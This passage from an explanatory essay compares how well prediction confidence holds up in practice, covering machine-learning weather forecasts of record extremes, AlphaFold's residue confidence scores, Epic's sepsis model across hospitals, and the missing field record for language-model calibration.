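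*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also used probabilities and included days without records. Its four machine-learning ensembles forecast record heat and cold better than ECMWF's ensemble at almost every range from two to ten days. For record wind, their advantage shrank at longer ranges and for more extreme records.

These results depend on the reference data, because no one measures the temperature everywhere. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the conditions from which ECMWF starts its forecasts. These contain 795,818 record cases for 2022, while ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contains 622,799. Only 317,268 cases are in both. A forecast calibrated against one dataset would get the number of records in the other wrong by more than a fifth.

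The two Google ensembles were worse than ECMWF's at predicting record heat three days ahead when ERA5 was the reference. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations they were better, as in the main analysis, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than ECMWF's at the stations, compared with 24% in the main analysis. The evidence for machine learning on record heat is therefore fairly good, but it comes mostly from one year, and a single heatwave can produce thousands of records.

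A local record may also be less unusual for a machine-learning model than it seems. Messori and colleagues describe two models that forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. The researchers who studied these forecasts think the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Another model, trained without strong tropical cyclones, struggled to predict the strongest ones.

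People can use a forecast without settling which system is best. In a cost-loss analysis that Messori and colleagues cite, ECMWF's physics-based forecast was more valuable when protection was cheap relative to the possible loss, because it correctly predicted more extremes. ECMWF's machine-learning forecast was more valuable when protection was expensive, because it produced fewer false alarms.

### AlphaFold's confidence score

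A protein is a chain of small units, called residues, that usually folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold predicts this shape and gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score estimates how well the distances between nearby atoms in the prediction match those in the real structure, so a score of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the residue is in the right place.

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaFold's developers found its estimates of its own accuracy unbiased overall, with a correlation of 0.76 between estimated and actual accuracy. The paper also compares predictions and published structures with 102 maps of electron density in protein crystals, calculated without using the published structures. This is a more direct check than the usual comparison of a prediction with a published structure,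 which is itself an interpretation of experimental data and may be wrong. On average, the published structures had a correlation of 0.86 with the maps, while the predictions had 0.56. When a prediction and a published structure differ, the error is therefore usually in the prediction.

To find out how the errors varied with confidence, they measured how far each residue was from its published position. They also compared pairs of published structures of the same protein in different crystals. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and bonded atoms are typically one to two ångströms apart.

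| Confidence score | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score separates accurate regions from inaccurate ones well, but one in ten of the residues with the highest scores was still more than 2 Å off. Flexibility can explain some of these errors, since 5% of residues differed by more than 2 Å between crystals. Most errors were small but a few were very large, so Terwilliger and colleagues recommend reporting both the median error and the share of positions that are badly wrong.

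They found no sign that the score was more reliable for the most important residues. Side chains, the parts of a residue that stick out from the main chain, often determine what a protein does. Of the side chains with a confidence of at least 70, 7% clearly contradicted the experimental data. The rate was also 7% among the 733 residues that the original publications discussed by name.

The tested proteins were unusual because 86% of their residues had confidence above 90, compared with only 36% of residues in human proteins. If the error rates in the table held for human proteins, about 42% of their residues would be more than 2 Å off, compared with 13% in the tested proteins. But many low-scoring regions in human proteins are probably disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape, so a low score there is a useful warning.

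The error rates in the table come from an earlier version of AlphaFold and may not apply to AlphaFold 3, which can fail differently. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the model, reports that AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts orderly structure in disordered regions, although usually with very low confidence.

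Biologists can use these predictions safely because an experiment often follows. An X-ray experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction but loses some of the information needed to reconstruct the structure, which a roughly correct model can supply. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, the predictions have worked for this even where models based on all the known structures had failed. Software converts the confidence score into an error estimate for each region, so that uncertain regions count for less.

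Researchers then compare the model with the data and correct the problem areas by hand, as *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* describes. In this use, a wrong prediction mostly wastes time. Someone who relies on the prediction alone has less protection against errors. Terwilliger and colleagues note that an error of 1.1 Å may hardly matter for comparing distantly related proteins but could mislead someone working out how a drug fits into a protein.

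### A sepsis score in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

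*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One likely cause of this variation is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards can look accurate without giving the doctor new information.

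Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

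| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version of Epic's model outperformed the old one at all four health systems, and the results were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But the threshold doesn't transfer from one health system to another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. All four health systems had adjusted the model before using it, so the results may be worse at hospitals that haven't.

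The last row of the table covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the score for them, so Wong and colleagues left them out. If we count them as missed, the share caught at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

The false alarms are also a serious burden. Of every 1,000 Michigan patients in the analysis, about 41 had sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them, along with about 163 patients who didn't have it. Such alerts are worthwhile only if catching one case early outweighs about seven unnecessary evaluations. That could well be true of sepsis, but staff who see mostly false alarms may begin to ignore the alerts.

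Hospitals use such scores partly because guidelines strongly recommend screening for sepsis, and the alternatives also make many mistakes. Wong and colleagues report that the new version outperforms several common screening scores. But hospitals don't always seem to have been cautious about accuracy when choosing a score. Wong and colleagues say health systems often adopt these tools without testing them locally, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

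### The missing record for language models

No comparable field record seems to exist for language models. Such a record would have to compare the confidence scores people relied on in their work with outcomes checked later. Companies may hold this kind of data privately.

The closest published evidence is an audit of a model already in use on people's own devices. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that the model's average reported confidence on factual questions was 98.8%, with an AUROC of 0.471. The questions came from benchmarks, so the audit can't show how often users faced confident mistakes. The Mozilla study described earlier used real software failures, but Mozilla had already dealt with them.

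Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that papers introducing new models and benchmarks regularly omit calibration, although most benchmarks already provide the data needed to measure it.

### Feedback, stability and the cost of error

Weather forecasters get an outcome for every forecast within days. Detecting that events forecast at 70% really happen 65% of the time takes about 320 independent forecasts, which a national service can collect quickly. AlphaFold's users get far less feedback, because experiments will test only a small share of its predictions for 200 million proteins.

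Plentiful feedback helps only if someone uses it. One Michigan hospital recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, yet three years passed between the release of Epic's first sepsis model and the 2021 validation. Hospitals had the outcomes all along but didn't routinely compare them with the model's scores.

Past accuracy also has to carry over to new cases. The chemistry of proteins doesn't change, so AlphaFold's accuracy should carry over as long as people use the same version on similar proteins. Weather is less stable because the climate is warming, but forecasters can notice and correct a gradual shift. Sepsis scores have to work in hospitals with different patients and routines. Language models may be the least stable case, since providers can replace a model at any time and people can ask it anything.

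An error does the least harm when something else will catch it. A crystallographer can check a prediction against experimental data, but a sepsis patient who is overlooked may die before anyone notices the mistake. People use weather forecasts to plan both picnics and evacuations, and if they receive probabilities, they can each choose their own threshold for acting. An error in a language model's answer can be as harmless as a wrong prediction in crystallography or as dangerous as a missed sepsis case, depending on whether anyone checks the answer before acting on it.

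### What observation cannot show

A weather record is a fair test of a forecast because acting on the forecast doesn't change the weather. Medical records can mislead because people try to prevent the outcome that a risk score predicts. Suppose a score correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of serious illness without treatment, and treatment prevents two-thirds of those illnesses. Only 10 patients become ill, so the score looks three times too high. If the hospital then lowers it to 10% and doctors stop treating such patients, 30 of the next 100 will become ill.

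Alerts can also make a score look better than it is. The sepsis studies count a patient as infected only if doctors took a culture, such as a blood sample, and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to do both. Suppose 13 of 100 flagged patients have sepsis. If the alerts lead doctors to test and treat 5 others for infection when their organs are failing for a different reason, the studies would count 18 correct alerts.

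Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The effect may be small, because they found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed in line with past rates after the new version arrived, and the old version had already been prompting doctors. But only the new version raised alerts during the study, so any remaining bias would favour it over the old one.

Records also leave out cases that nobody checks. Sepsis that doctors never recognised or treated doesn't count as sepsis in these data. If a model flagged 60 of 100 recorded cases, and both the model and the doctors missed another 20, the model caught 50% of all cases, not 60%. Similarly, tests of AlphaFold against crystal data exclude proteins that don't form usable crystals.

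A company that checks only a language model's low-scoring answers has no record of the model's confident mistakes, which may be the most important cases. The random audit described earlier would provide that record.

Running a score silently, so that staff never see it, would prevent it from affecting the outcomes. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A silent test also can't show whether alerts help patients, because nobody acts on them. Finding that out requires a trial that randomizes whether staff see the alerts.

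*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports such a trial in an emergency department. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when staff saw the sepsis warning and 3.0 hours when they didn't.
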